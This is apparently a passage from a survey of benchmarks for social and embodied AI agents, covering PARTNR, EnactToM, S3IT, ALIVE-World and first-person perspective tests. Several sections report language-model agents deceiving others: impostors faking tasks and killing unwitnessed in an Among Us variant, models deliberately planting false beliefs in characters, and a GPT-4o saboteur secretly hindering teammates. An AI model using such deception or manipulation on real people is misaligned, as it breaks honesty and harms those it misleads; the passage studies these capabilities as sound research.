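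Nonverbal deception seems to matter when a game allows it. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where two impostors and six crewmates see the world as images. Across 192 games between copies of the same model, impostors' wins correlated most strongly with killing when few witnesses were around and fleeing afterwards. Of the six models compared in detail, the three most successful impostors faked tasks over six times as often as the three least successful. Ahn and colleagues note that this link may partly reflect general competence, but it suggests that a silent game can be a meaningful test of deception.

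In the same study, the models needed help to play at all. Impostors with only a first-person view killed nobody in ten games. The few crewmates that Ahn and colleagues tested under the same restriction also failed to navigate and finish their tasks. In every other experiment, agents got a written map with each player's last known position. Like SocialGrid's oracle, the map removes a spatial problem to expose the social one. With that help, crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, but they voted out the impostors in only seven of those wins and finished their tasks first in the other 98.

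## PARTNR and EnactToM: sharing housework with partners who know different things

In SocialGrid, an agent has to work out which of the others is lying. In PARTNR and EnactToM, the other characters mostly want the same thing as the agent, such as a tidy kitchen. The hard part is keeping track of what they are doing and what they know. Both benchmarks use simulated homes from the Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset.

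### A hundred thousand chores

At Meta, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, paired a simulated robot with a simulated person and gave them a shared instruction in everyday English. PARTNR has 100,000 of these tasks, spread over 60 houses with 5,819 different objects. They come in four types:

- constraint-free tasks, in which either partner can do any part, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink
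- spatial tasks, such as putting books next to each other on a shelf
- temporal tasks, such as taking the candles off the table before bringing the plates
- heterogeneous tasks, which include something the robot can't do, such as washing dishes

A language model wrote the tasks from a list of the rooms, furniture and objects in each house. Chang and colleagues used the simulator to discard impossible tasks, such as clearing the living room in a house that has none. People then corrected and varied the rest to produce 1,000 valid instructions, and the model adapted these to other houses. For example, it might change "Clear all dishes from the living room" to "Clear all toys from the bedroom".

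In BabyAI, a small grammar fixes the meaning of every command, so checking success is simple. PARTNR's instructions are worded freely, which makes checking harder, so a language model writes a separate checking program for each one. In one task, the partners must bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. The program for this task checks three conditions: two cups are in the kitchen, two are full, and two are on the table. The same two cups must meet all three conditions, but only the last two conditions have to hold at the end. The program examines the whole episode, so it can also check the order of events. "Percent complete" is the share of conditions met, and a task counts as a success only at 100%.

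The model got about half of these programs right at first, and 92% once it had a corrected program for a similar task to copy. About 90% of the instructions were sound, so roughly 83% of the mass-produced tasks are correct. People checked all 2,000 tasks in the validation and test sets.

### Two people are faster than one, and two models are slower

A language model controls a character by choosing from a short list of actions, such as exploring a room, picking something up or waiting. The model reads a text description of the house, which at first doesn't include where the objects are. Chang and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. In the tests below, the simulator gave the models exact information about what was in view and carried out their actions reliably.

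| Who does the task | Success | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model with one character | 73% | 2,519 |
| One model controlling both characters | 74% | 2,298 |
| Two models, one for each character | 73% | 3,295 |
| One person | 93% | 3,047 |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 |
| A person and Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 4,268 |
| A person and a specially trained 8B model | 92% | 3,443 |

Adding a second person cut the number of steps by 22%, while adding a second model raised it by 31%. One model controlling both characters was slightly faster than a model working alone, so the delay came from having to guess what the partner was doing. The two separate models couldn't message each other, and the share of actions that didn't advance the task was four times as high as with one model.

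People partnered with a model were slower than people working alone. The robot did 16% of the work when Llama 3.1 70B controlled it, compared with 59% when a second person did. With an 8B model that Chang and colleagues had trained on the larger model's successful runs, it did 26%. They attribute this gain to the smaller model's speed. It responds 8.6 times as fast, so slow responses probably caused part of the apparent coordination problem.

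Chang and colleagues summarize the gap between people and models as a 93% success rate against 30%. The 30% comes from a version in which the robot relied on an object detector and on learned movement skills that often failed. With learned skills but perfect perception, the models succeeded 57% of the time. When both perception and skills were perfect, the gap between people and models shrank from 63 points to 20. Adding a partner slowed the models but did not lower their success rate. A later study of what partners learn about each other, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), sensibly keeps perception and skills perfect.

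### Secrets, closed rooms and scarce messages

PARTNR's partners receive the same instruction, and neither starts with information the other needs. *LLawCo* (2026) later added dialogue to PARTNR, and *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) gave each partner a private view and made each message use up a planning step.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that know different things. Nearly all of its 300 tasks have two or three agents. Every agent reads the same vague description, such as an order to reset the house for inspection, but the details are given privately to individual agents. One agent may know which cabinet to use, while only another is allowed into the room it is in.

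Every task bars some agents from some rooms and limits how many messages each agent can send, sometimes to a single message. In 57% of tasks, agents can message only certain partners, so a fact may have to pass through a third agent. In 16%, an object in one room controls something in another, and the agent using it can't see the effect. Half the tasks also give agents private side goals.

A secret may contain a fact, such as "You cannot enter hallway_2", but not a plan. In early versions, some secrets told agents whom to ask and what to pass on. The agents followed these instructions and nearly always succeeded, so Juneja and colleagues banned such secrets.

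EnactToM's agents act through commands such as "open" and "place" and can search for objects with a tool. Like PARTNR's planners, they don't have to control their movements directly.

### A bowl on a table, at depth 2

Juneja and colleagues write K_A(φ) for "agent A knows the fact φ". K_A(φ) is true if A has observed φ or received it in a message. A goal's depth is the number of nested K operators it contains. "A knows that the bowl is on the table" has depth 1, and "A knows that B knows that the bowl is on the table" has depth 2. The benchmark stops at depth 3 because deeper chains are hard even for people.

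Their worked example has two agents. B is in the room with the bowl and the table, and can send A two messages. The goal has three parts:

bowl on table, and K_A(K_B(bowl on table)), and cabinet open.

To check that the agents can reach this goal, Juneja and colleagues use an ordinary planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions but has no concept of knowing. They therefore turn knowledge into plain facts that actions can switch on:

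1. "B knows the bowl is on the table" becomes a fact that starts out false. So do "A knows the bowl is on the table" and "A knows that B knows".
2. An "observe" action makes the fact about B true once the bowl is on the table.
3. "Inform" actions make the facts about A true. Each one uses up one of B's two messages, and B can't report knowing something until it does.
4. The planner looks for a sequence that puts the bowl on the table, opens the cabinet, and makes "B knows" and "A knows that B knows" true.

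In the plan they give, B places the bowl, sees it there, tells A that the bowl is on the table, and then tells A that it knows this. Another agent opens the cabinet. The plan works, so the task is solvable. (It wastes a message, because the rewritten goal doesn't require A to know where the bowl is. Between people, "I've put the bowl on the table" would do both jobs.)

The planner proves only that a solution exists. Two language models also judge each task on eight criteria, including whether it needs every agent and whether the secrets give away a plan. Agents then attempt the task in a trial run with all the secrets public, and Juneja and colleagues drop the task if the agents fail. Without this step, 51% of generated tasks would have been impossible even with full information. In a manual check of 50 tasks, the stated depth was right in 49.

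The scoring, however, counts a run as solved once the physical goals are met, here the bowl on the table and the cabinet open. The knowledge goal is tested separately by a question at the end, which asks A to predict what B would report about the bowl. If B placed the bowl without writing to anyone and the cabinet was open, the run would count as solved, though A would probably answer wrong. The judges are supposed to reject tasks that become trivial without their knowledge goals, and hidden details such as the right table usually make agents communicate. But the stated depth applies to the question, and agents may be able to solve the task with less.

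### Three out of three

Juneja and colleagues tested seven models on a standard and a hard set of tasks, running each task three times. The table gives average success over single runs, and the last row averages the rows above it.

| Model | Standard, tasks solved | Standard, belief questions | Hard, tasks solved | Hard, belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
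| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The headline result is that on the hard set no model solved any task in all three runs, while the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. The first figure requires success in all three runs, but the second is a single-run average. On single runs, the models scored 5.2% on tasks and 45.0% on belief questions. When all three runs must succeed, the scores are zero and about 16%. Both gaps are wide, but the zero adds little information, because a model that solves a task 5% of the time will succeed in all three runs only about once in 8,000 sets of three. The scores move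 in steps of 2.5 points, so they must come from 40 tasks in each set, not the full 150.

The hard set was also built to be difficult for models. The program that writes the tasks works from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. A further filter normally kept a task only if a model failed it when the secrets were private and solved it when they were public. The scores therefore don't measure how often models would fail at ordinary shared housework. The low scores of the Gemini models and o3 are more informative, because their failures weren't among the examples.

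On the standard set, the gap between answering and acting disappears on average. Four of the seven models acted better than they answered, including Gemini-Pro, which scored 39.2% on the tasks and 27.5% on the questions. GPT-5.4 did equally well at both, and only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini answered better. The gap appears on the hard set because task success was 13 points lower than on the standard set and question success was 26 points higher. It is unclear why the questions became easier.

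Some scores are also too low because Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 didn't complete all their runs, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing ones as failures. They also didn't test people on the tasks, so nobody knows how well a human team would do with so few messages. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 of them to failures to share or use knowledge. In one run, three agents had to put a picture frame on the right cabinet. Agent 0 knew which cabinet it was but couldn't enter the kitchen, and it spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. By then agent 1 had guessed a different cabinet, and agent 2 had put the frame there. In another run, an agent that could write to only one partner tried twice to reach someone else. Between the two attempts,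 it used its message on a minor matter instead of naming the right table.

These are clear cases of an agent ignoring what its partners needed, but others are less convincing. In eight of the 40 runs, an agent did something but didn't make sure the right partner knew. In the published example, an agent opened a fridge and didn't mention it. The scoring counts the open fridge but not whether the agent mentioned it, so silence alone can't have made the team fail. The team seems more likely to have failed because the same agent was still looking for a bottle.

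In another example, the shared goal was to have the fridge open, and one agent's private goal was to have it closed. The agent announced that it would close the fridge and then did. Juneja and colleagues count this as a failure to predict how teammates would react, but the agent could not have met both goals. They also fault two agents for admitting at the start that their private goals conflicted with the shared one, though such openness would be desirable in a household robot.

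*ToMAS* (2026) builds a theory-of-mind test from the failures of teams of language models. It cites the zero scores but similarly cautions that some coordination failures come from poor protocols or tools and don't involve beliefs about a partner.

### Why Riemer and colleagues call the tests broken

EnactToM bases its two scores on Riemer and colleagues' distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting another agent) and functional theory of mind (using that prediction to act well). They object that researchers test language models the way psychologists test people. A person who can say where Sally will look for her ball will normally use that knowledge when dealing with Sally, so asking the question is a good enough test. But language models can give persuasive explanations that have little to do with how they chose, so a right answer doesn't guarantee a sensible action. Van Duijn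 and colleagues think this criticism is more fundamental than the usual ones, that models may have seen the test questions before or may rely on superficial cues.

Their main evidence comes from Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. They compared each model's regret per round with that of an imaginary player who responded perfectly to the model's predictions. Mixtral, an open model, predicted 96.7% of moves correctly, but its regret was 0.54 points per round, compared with 0.05 for the imaginary player and 0.08 for a simple program that kept a table of past results.

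Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points a round when the prompt contained the partner's actual next move, so its problem was choosing its own move rather than predicting its partner's.

Riemer and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a game tests adaptation. They take the best strategy against one partner, use it against another, and measure how far its score falls short of the best possible. In Rock Paper Scissors, Paper is the best reply to a partner who always plays Rock. It falls short by one point a round against a partner who always plays Paper and by two against one who always plays Scissors, so its average loss across the three partners is 1.0. If one strategy is best with every partner, the loss is zero, and the game can't show whether an agent adapts.

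A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was an exception. It lost only 0.07 points a round, less than the simple program, but predicted just 63.7% of its partner's moves. Against a partner whose moves changed in response to the game, it lost 0.91 points a round. Training models to reason has since become normal, so the finding that models predict well and play badly may no longer hold for simple partners. The exception strengthens the broader claim that neither ability guarantees the other.

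### Objections and replies

Riemer and colleagues answer several objections, including that game theory recommends playing the three moves evenly because no opponent can exploit a player who does this. They reply that this strategy protects against the worst possible opponent, but a model in use meets particular people who often play badly. They concede that the strategy would be ideal if every player were an AI, and that people won't want a model to exploit them when their interests conflict.

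Another objection is that prediction is enough when a person makes the decision. They accept this for some uses, but say that a recommended action would usually help even then, and that prediction scores are a poor guide to whether a model should act alone. They also respond to the objection that a little training would solve their games, saying that companies don't retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt during the conversation.

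They also defend the word "broken" because trusting a model to act just because it answers questions well could be dangerous. That is a good reason not to use the tests to decide whether a model can be trusted to act, but it doesn't make them bad tests of prediction, which is all that some of them were designed to measure.

EnactToM requires action, as they demand, but it doesn't measure quite what they define. Their score compares one agent's behavior with the best possible response to its partners, while EnactToM scores the whole team. An agent that does everything right therefore still fails if a partner keeps private information to itself.

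### The same problem, asked and acted

The cleanest test of the gap gives a model the same problem in both forms. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, did this in a text world of rooms, objects and characters. In the acting version, the model has to create a belief. To make Liam wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, it can let Liam see it there, send him out and then move it. In the question version, the model reads a story with the same outcome and answers questions about who believes what. These are the results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from their counts:

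| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Three of these models show the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe, but GPT-5 doesn't. It was also the only model to beat the human participants at creating beliefs. Its acting and answering scores are close, but it succeeded on 74 tasks only by acting and on 62 only by answering, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could do. The acting version is simpler than real life, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and never act on their own.

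*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) also uses a game for two players who can't talk. Each has a profession, and both win if they pick the same word from a list of four. Suppose a nurse knows that the other player is a pilot, but the pilot doesn't know the nurse's profession. The nurse should pick the word related to pilots, and the pilot should expect this. Gemini 3.1 Pro got this right nearly every time, while most of the other models, many of them small, were right 20% to 30% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was a common word unrelated to either profession. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled with this unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

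Neither of these tests involves a body. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) puts two agents in a 3D room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which box it is and has to help or mislead the other through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. Most of the 11 vision-language models tested couldn't point their gaze and movements consistently towards a box. When a model did send clear signals, its partner usually failed to follow them. Instructing the models to consider the other agent's beliefs made no reliable difference. A hybrid system that joins a language model to a hand-built module for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition, so the task is possible. None of the vision-language models had more than 15 billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether a model as good as GPT-5 at arranging what others see could also do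 it through its own gaze and movements.

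## S3IT and ALIVE-World: social tasks among simulated characters

The other characters in S3IT and ALIVE-World have their own tastes and feelings, unlike the partners in PARTNR and EnactToM, and the agent succeeds by pleasing or persuading them. Each character has a written persona, as in LIGHT, but here a language model plays the role in a three-dimensional room.

### Seating the guests

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S3IT*, give an agent a room or set of rooms with 4 to 13 chairs and ask it to seat a group of guests. The guests come from an invented town of 59 people, each with an age, a job, relatives and interests. They have three kinds of wishes:

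- 11 kinds of embodied preference, which concern the chair, such as seeing the television, sitting away from the kitchen or having chopsticks
- 18 kinds of social preference, which concern the neighbours, such as sitting with classmates or with someone who wants to discuss research
- 12 kinds of conflict, such as a family quarrel, which mean that two guests shouldn't sit next to each other

Each wish has one of three strengths.

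The agent works through three stages. It interviews the guests and writes a profile of each, then explores the room, and finally drafts a plan, checks it against the profiles and revises it. Because this order is fixed, the agent does not have to decide when to stop talking and look, as SocialAI's agent does.

Exploration is only partly first-person. The agent picks from a fixed set of viewpoints and gets an image from each, rather than moving a body through the scene, and it also has a picture of the layout. Interaction is also limited, because guests answer questions about their wishes but take no part in making the plan, which a program scores.

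To make a problem, the generator seats the guests at random and then writes wishes that fit that arrangement, so at least one perfect plan always exists. It varies the difficulty by changing the room, the preferences and the conflicts. Sun and colleagues generated 7,000 problems at 70 levels of difficulty and tested models on one problem from each level.

### Four guests, two tables and one conflict

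Suppose two tables have two chairs each. At the first table, chair 1 faces the television and chair 2 has its back to it. At the second, chair 3 is beside the air conditioner and chair 4 is not. Ana wants to see the television (strength 3). Carla wants to sit with her classmate Ana (strength 2). Ben wants to avoid the air conditioner (strength 1). Ana and Ben have quarrelled (strength 3), and Dov has no wishes.

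Four guests can fill four chairs in 24 ways. Ruling out the eight that put Ana and Ben at the same table leaves 16. Carla's wish leaves eight, with Ana and Carla at one table and Ben and Dov at the other. Ana has to take chair 1, which leaves two, and Ben has to take chair 4, which leaves one.

An agent that mixes up chairs 3 and 4 would seat Ben by the air conditioner and get everything else right. S3IT's scoring penalises this more than one might expect. For each category of wish, it finds the share x that the plan satisfies, weighted by strength, and converts it with the curve

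F(x) = −10.87x⁵ + 21.99x⁴ − 12.65x³ + 2.568x² − 0.045x.

Satisfying half the wishes in a category earns about 0.07, three-quarters earns 0.45, and all of them earns 0.99. If the three kinds of wish are the categories, their total strengths are 4 for the chairs, 2 for the neighbours and 3 for the conflict. Ben's mistake leaves three-quarters of the first category satisfied, so the score is

(4 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.99) / 9 ≈ 0.75,

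or 75 out of 100. A plain weighted share would have been 89. Sun and colleagues chose the curve from experience and concede that it may be subjective.

### Why seating plans are NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems. "Fast" means the solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

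*Creating Seating Plans* (Lewis and Carroll, 2016) shows the connection for weddings. Each guest is a dot, a line joins any two guests who must sit at different tables, and each table is a colour. A good plan is a colouring in which no line joins two dots of the same colour, and deciding whether a given number of colours is enough is a famously difficult problem. S3IT's conflicts apply only to immediate neighbours, so another example from the paper is closer to it. To keep enemies out of adjacent seats at a round table, the planner has to find a loop that visits every guest once and steps only between guests who get along. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which belongs to the same family of difficult problems.

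Seating guests is no easier when their preferences vary in strength. *Optimal Seat Arrangement* (Ceylan, Chen and Roy, 2023) scores a seating plan by adding up how much each guest likes the people in adjacent seats. Finding the plan with the highest total is NP-hard even if no connected group has more than three seats. It becomes trivial only in special cases, such as when every seat is next to every other.

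These results describe how the work grows with the number of guests, but S3IT's groups are small. If every chair is filled, the single-table rooms allow 24, 120 or 720 plans, the ten-chair room about 3.6 million, and the largest set of rooms about 6.2 billion. An ordinary computer can check them all. Sun and colleagues don't report a solver that does this as a baseline, but one given the wishes and the room would get the maximum score, because every problem has a perfect plan.

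### Exploring was the stage that failed

Sun and colleagues tested ten models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 47.8, followed by OpenAI's o3 (43.1), GPT-5 (42.7) and o4-mini (41.4). The other six, including Claude 4.5 at 23.1, scored between 19 and 30. To find the weak stage, Sun and colleagues gave three of the models a correct description of the room in place of their own exploration:

| | Chair wishes | Neighbour wishes | Conflicts | Overall |
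|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 56.2 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| With the correct room | 78.5 | 66.7 | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| o3 | 32.9 | 53.8 | 89.0 | 43.1 |
| With the correct room | 80.1 | 75.0 | 94.4 | 79.8 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 62.5 | 28.3 |
| With the correct room | 86.1 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten problems | 36.3 | 51.0 | 89.3 | 41.4 |
| Three people, the same ten problems | 90.6 | 77.9 | 89.8 | 84.7 |

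The agents failed mainly at exploring. The scores for neighbours and conflicts also rose, because an agent needs to know which chairs are adjacent before it can separate two enemies.

S3IT doesn't score the asking stage separately. Even with the correct room, the three models fell 20 to 25 points short of the maximum, and that shortfall covers both asking and optimising. Some of it probably comes from optimising. Models handled wishes about a named relationship better than wishes about a group, such as "peers", where they had to work out who qualified.

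The comparison with people is rough because the three participants were experts and took an average of 165 minutes for ten problems. The scoring curve also widens the gap. If each score came from evenly satisfied wishes, 84.7 would mean satisfying about 91% of them and 41.4 about 73%.

### A shop and a committee

*From Vision to Interaction* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALIVE-World, where the other characters react throughout the interaction. In one scenario, the tested model is a seller in a clothing shop with one to three customers. In the other, the model and three other committee members must agree on a decision such as how to split a budget, and the model tries to get its own proposal adopted. Each episode lasts up to 15 simulated minutes.

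The agent sees a rendered first-person view and receives the conversation and the rough positions of people nearby as text. It moves with commands such as "move towards this customer", so it doesn't have to steer. It can look at someone, point, raise a hand, speak or interrupt. Speech takes ten simulated seconds per 150 characters, and listeners receive it bit by bit, so they can interrupt. The simulated clock doesn't count a model's computing time, so slow models aren't penalized, unlike in PARTNR's trials with people.

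Each character has a persona that covers its background, values, current life and way of making decisions. Before it acts, the language model playing it answers three prompts:

1. A quick emotional reaction. Is the seller too close, too pushy or ignoring me? This updates the character's mood and a score from 0 to 10 for its attitude to the seller.
2. A slower assessment. Does this coat suit my needs, and did the seller answer my question? This updates a score for its intention to buy each item.
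3. A choice of action that takes both into account.

A customer may therefore like a dress and still leave because the seller kept crowding her.

The tested model has to state what it thinks others are doing and feeling. Xu and colleagues compare these statements with the simulator's records and with the characters' internal states. They also measure whether attitudes and intentions improve and whether the agent reaches its goal. They tested 12 models, seven of which are in the table:

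| Model | Shop: positions right | Shop: intentions right | Shop: customers who bought | Committee: gaze targets right | Committee: own proposal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.6% | 80.9% | 43.8% | 53.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0% | 74.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 52.2% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.7% | 68.8% | 56.3% | 33.3% | 61.0% |
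| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 69.2% | 53.1% | 47.5% | 71.6% |
| o3 | 75.7% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 49.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 64.3% | 60.2% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 54.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that perceiving people well doesn't guarantee influencing them. Gemini 3 Pro was best at reading gestures, positions, emotions and intentions in the shop, yet sold to fewer customers than five other models. o3 was the worst of the 12 models at reading gestures but tied for second in sales.

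However, 11 of the 12 sales figures are exact multiples of 1/32, so each seems to be based on about 32 customers. If so, Claude Opus 4.6 sold to 20 of them and Gemini 3 Pro to 14, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap with the weakest model, which sold to five, is much less likely to be chance.

Every model had trouble following gaze. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, mistook a glance between two other members for one directed at itself. Several models also sold less to three customers than to one. A seller would wait outside the fitting room while the other customers gave up and left.

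Xu and colleagues didn't put a person in the seller's role or test a seller who does nothing. Some customers might buy without help, and a committee would often adopt part of a silent member's proposal, because other members may have started with similar views. Without such controls, it is hard to tell how much of a 60% score comes from the agent's social skill.

### What language models add as characters

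ALIVE-World's characters can take offence at things nobody listed in advance, whereas SocialAI's scripted peers respond only to what their rules cover. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that ALIVE-World's approach works. Ten people rated recorded interactions on a five-point scale. For sensitivity to social cues, the characters scored 4.62, compared with 2.75 for a model that had only a persona. Without the slower assessment, the rating for natural behaviour fell from 4.31 to 1.81.

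The ten raters also imagined themselves as the character at various moments and scored its attitude and intention. Their scores correlated with the character's own at about 0.7, slightly higher than the 0.67 correlation between raters. This supports using the internal scores, but the raters were judging simulated shoppers, and the study doesn't show that real shoppers would react the same way.

Customers with different personas also preferred different sellers. Impulsive customers responded most to o3, and those who cared about quality responded most to Claude Opus 4.6. Xu and colleagues take this as validation of the personas. The result shows that the personas affect behaviour, but the customers may be acting out a language model's idea of an impulsive shopper.

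### Less repeatable, and sometimes out of character

A language model is harder to keep the same for every agent than a scripted opponent, because its replies vary and its owner may withdraw it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, couldn't reuse one model from an earlier benchmark because it had been retired. They studied τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer, and found that the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

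ALIVE-World has the same problem. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each character one of four models and kept the assignment fixed for every agent they tested. But the rankings produced by different character models had a correlation of 0.72 in the shop and 0.68 on the committee. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.72 means that a model typically moves two or three places depending on which model plays the customers.

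Models can also drop their assigned role and begin talking like their partner. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 conversations, mostly between customers and sellers. In one, a customer's agent started to sound like the hotel it was bargaining with. The rate of such failures ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting, and averaged about 33% for reasoning models. Customers' agents failed this way more often than sellers', usually after seven or more turns. The transaction usually went through anyway, so a success rate would not reveal the problem. Requiring structured replies cut the rate to 9%. ALIVE-World's characters also answer in a fixed format, and every prompt includes their persona, which may explain why raters gave them 4.56 out of 5 for staying in character.

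Simulated users can also fail in a subtler way, without breaking role. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that two simulated users with identical personas can start to act like different people when they talk to different agents. If one seller's customer becomes easier to please, that seller looks better than it is. Specifying more of the persona in advance reduces the effect. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) has more encouraging results. It tests whether a model's actions in surveys, chats, websites and desktop software fit a trait in its persona that the test never names. The best models passed up to 84.7% of the time.

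### An easier crowd than real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of τ-bench customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom complained. A prompt meant to make one model more human made some of its habits more like people's but made it less like them overall.

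This probably makes S3IT's interviews easier than interviews with real guests, who might mention a family quarrel only after some tactful questions. Sun and colleagues suggest adding uncooperative guests as an extension. Otherwise, flaws in the simulated characters affect S3IT's scoring less than ALIVE-World's, because S3IT's correct plan is set before anyone speaks. A guest who misremembers a preference can mislead the agent but can't change that plan. In ALIVE-World, the characters' feelings and purchases determine most of the score, so a customer who is too easy to please raises it directly.

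A model might also do better with characters that resemble it, and all four models that played ALIVE-World's characters were among the 12 tested. The results don't show a clear advantage. In the shop, the two Claude models, which played no characters, came first and tied for second. On the committee, the top two were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, which both played characters. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better with a GPT-4o customer than with most others, though its results varied less between runs. A proper test would compare each model's scores when its own copies play the characters with its scores when other models do, but Xu and colleagues give only the overall correlations.

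Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated characters for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people playing the characters to check that the ranking holds. In S3IT, people took the agent's place but not the guests'. In ALIVE-World, they judged the characters but didn't play them. Neither benchmark has yet had this check.

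## SoMi-ToM and EgoGapBench: understanding others from a first-person view

In ALIVE-World, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistook someone else's glance for one directed at itself. An agent can make this mistake only when other people are present. An agent that explores a house alone to answer questions about its objects never has to work out which of several bodies is its own.

### First-person input and first-person perspective

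First-person input is an egocentric observation, such as a camera image. First-person perspective is the ability to treat the observer's position as one's own when working out what belongs to whom and what to do next. Someone watching a cyclist's helmet-camera video gets first-person input. If another cyclist sticks out an arm to turn left, the viewer needs the rider's perspective to know that the rider isn't the one turning.

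Grid worlds avoid the problem because the agent's own cell is always in the same place in its view, and text adventures avoid it by naming everyone. Footage from a wearable camera doesn't show the wearer in a fixed place or name anyone, and the wearer may appear only as a pair of hands.

*Ego-Grounding for Personalized Question-Answering in Egocentric Videos* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell the camera wearer from everyone else. Its 5,012 questions cover the wearer's own things and actions in 541 videos. In one video, the wearer wipes their hands on a red rag in a workshop and leaves it on a steering wheel. After 26 seconds, every model correctly identified the wearer's rag. Later, when that rag was out of view and another person nearby had a similar one, every model got the same question wrong.

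GPT-5 answered 46.1% of the questions correctly, and people answered 84.7%. Memory accounts for part of that gap. Most models received 32 still frames, or about one every 17 seconds for a question at the end of a nine-minute video. They improved when Xiao and colleagues showed them the frames that contained the answer. In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) found that models came close to people at inferring a camera wearer's goal but did worse on the wearer's current beliefs and next actions.

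Models also make the opposite error, giving the camera's view when asked for someone else's. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put a toy monkey opposite the camera, with a printed card between them, and asked 103 open models what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the right choice is "18". The models were right 9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 76% of their answers repeated the camera's view.

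The monkey test may understate the models' ability. Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright with the monkey facing its back, where there would be nothing to read, but the answers they count as correct fit a card lying flat between two viewers. In a separate test of 24 models, the models recognised that the monkey's view was different in 90.4% of answers, so they mostly failed at working out how it differed.

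A robot can sense the angles of its own joints, which gives it a clue that video alone doesn't. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, filmed a robot from outside, so that it saw itself much as in a mirror. They gave models the image and the joint angles and asked which body matched. With two identical robots in the scene, GPT-5.5 was right 61.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained to match joint readings with images from the same moment was right 99.5% of the time, without ever being told which body was which.

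### Three crafters, one of them a saboteur

*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) records three Minecraft characters, Jack, Jane and John, all controlled by GPT-4o, as they try to make something together, such as a boat, a chest or a stone pickaxe. In 20 of the 35 tasks, everyone cooperates. In the other 15, Jane has secret instructions to hinder the others. She can distract them with irrelevant talk, carry off the crafting table or put blocks in their way.

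The models under test only answer three-option multiple-choice questions about the recordings and don't play themselves, whereas in PARTNR and EnactToM an agent has to act on what its partners know.

In 1,050 of the questions, the model takes the role of one character partway through a game and lists the items that it or another character has. It receives an average of 2.4 screenshots, the conversation so far, the crafting rules, and the game's feedback on its own character's actions but not on the others'. Of these questions, 350 are about the model's own character and 700 are about another character.

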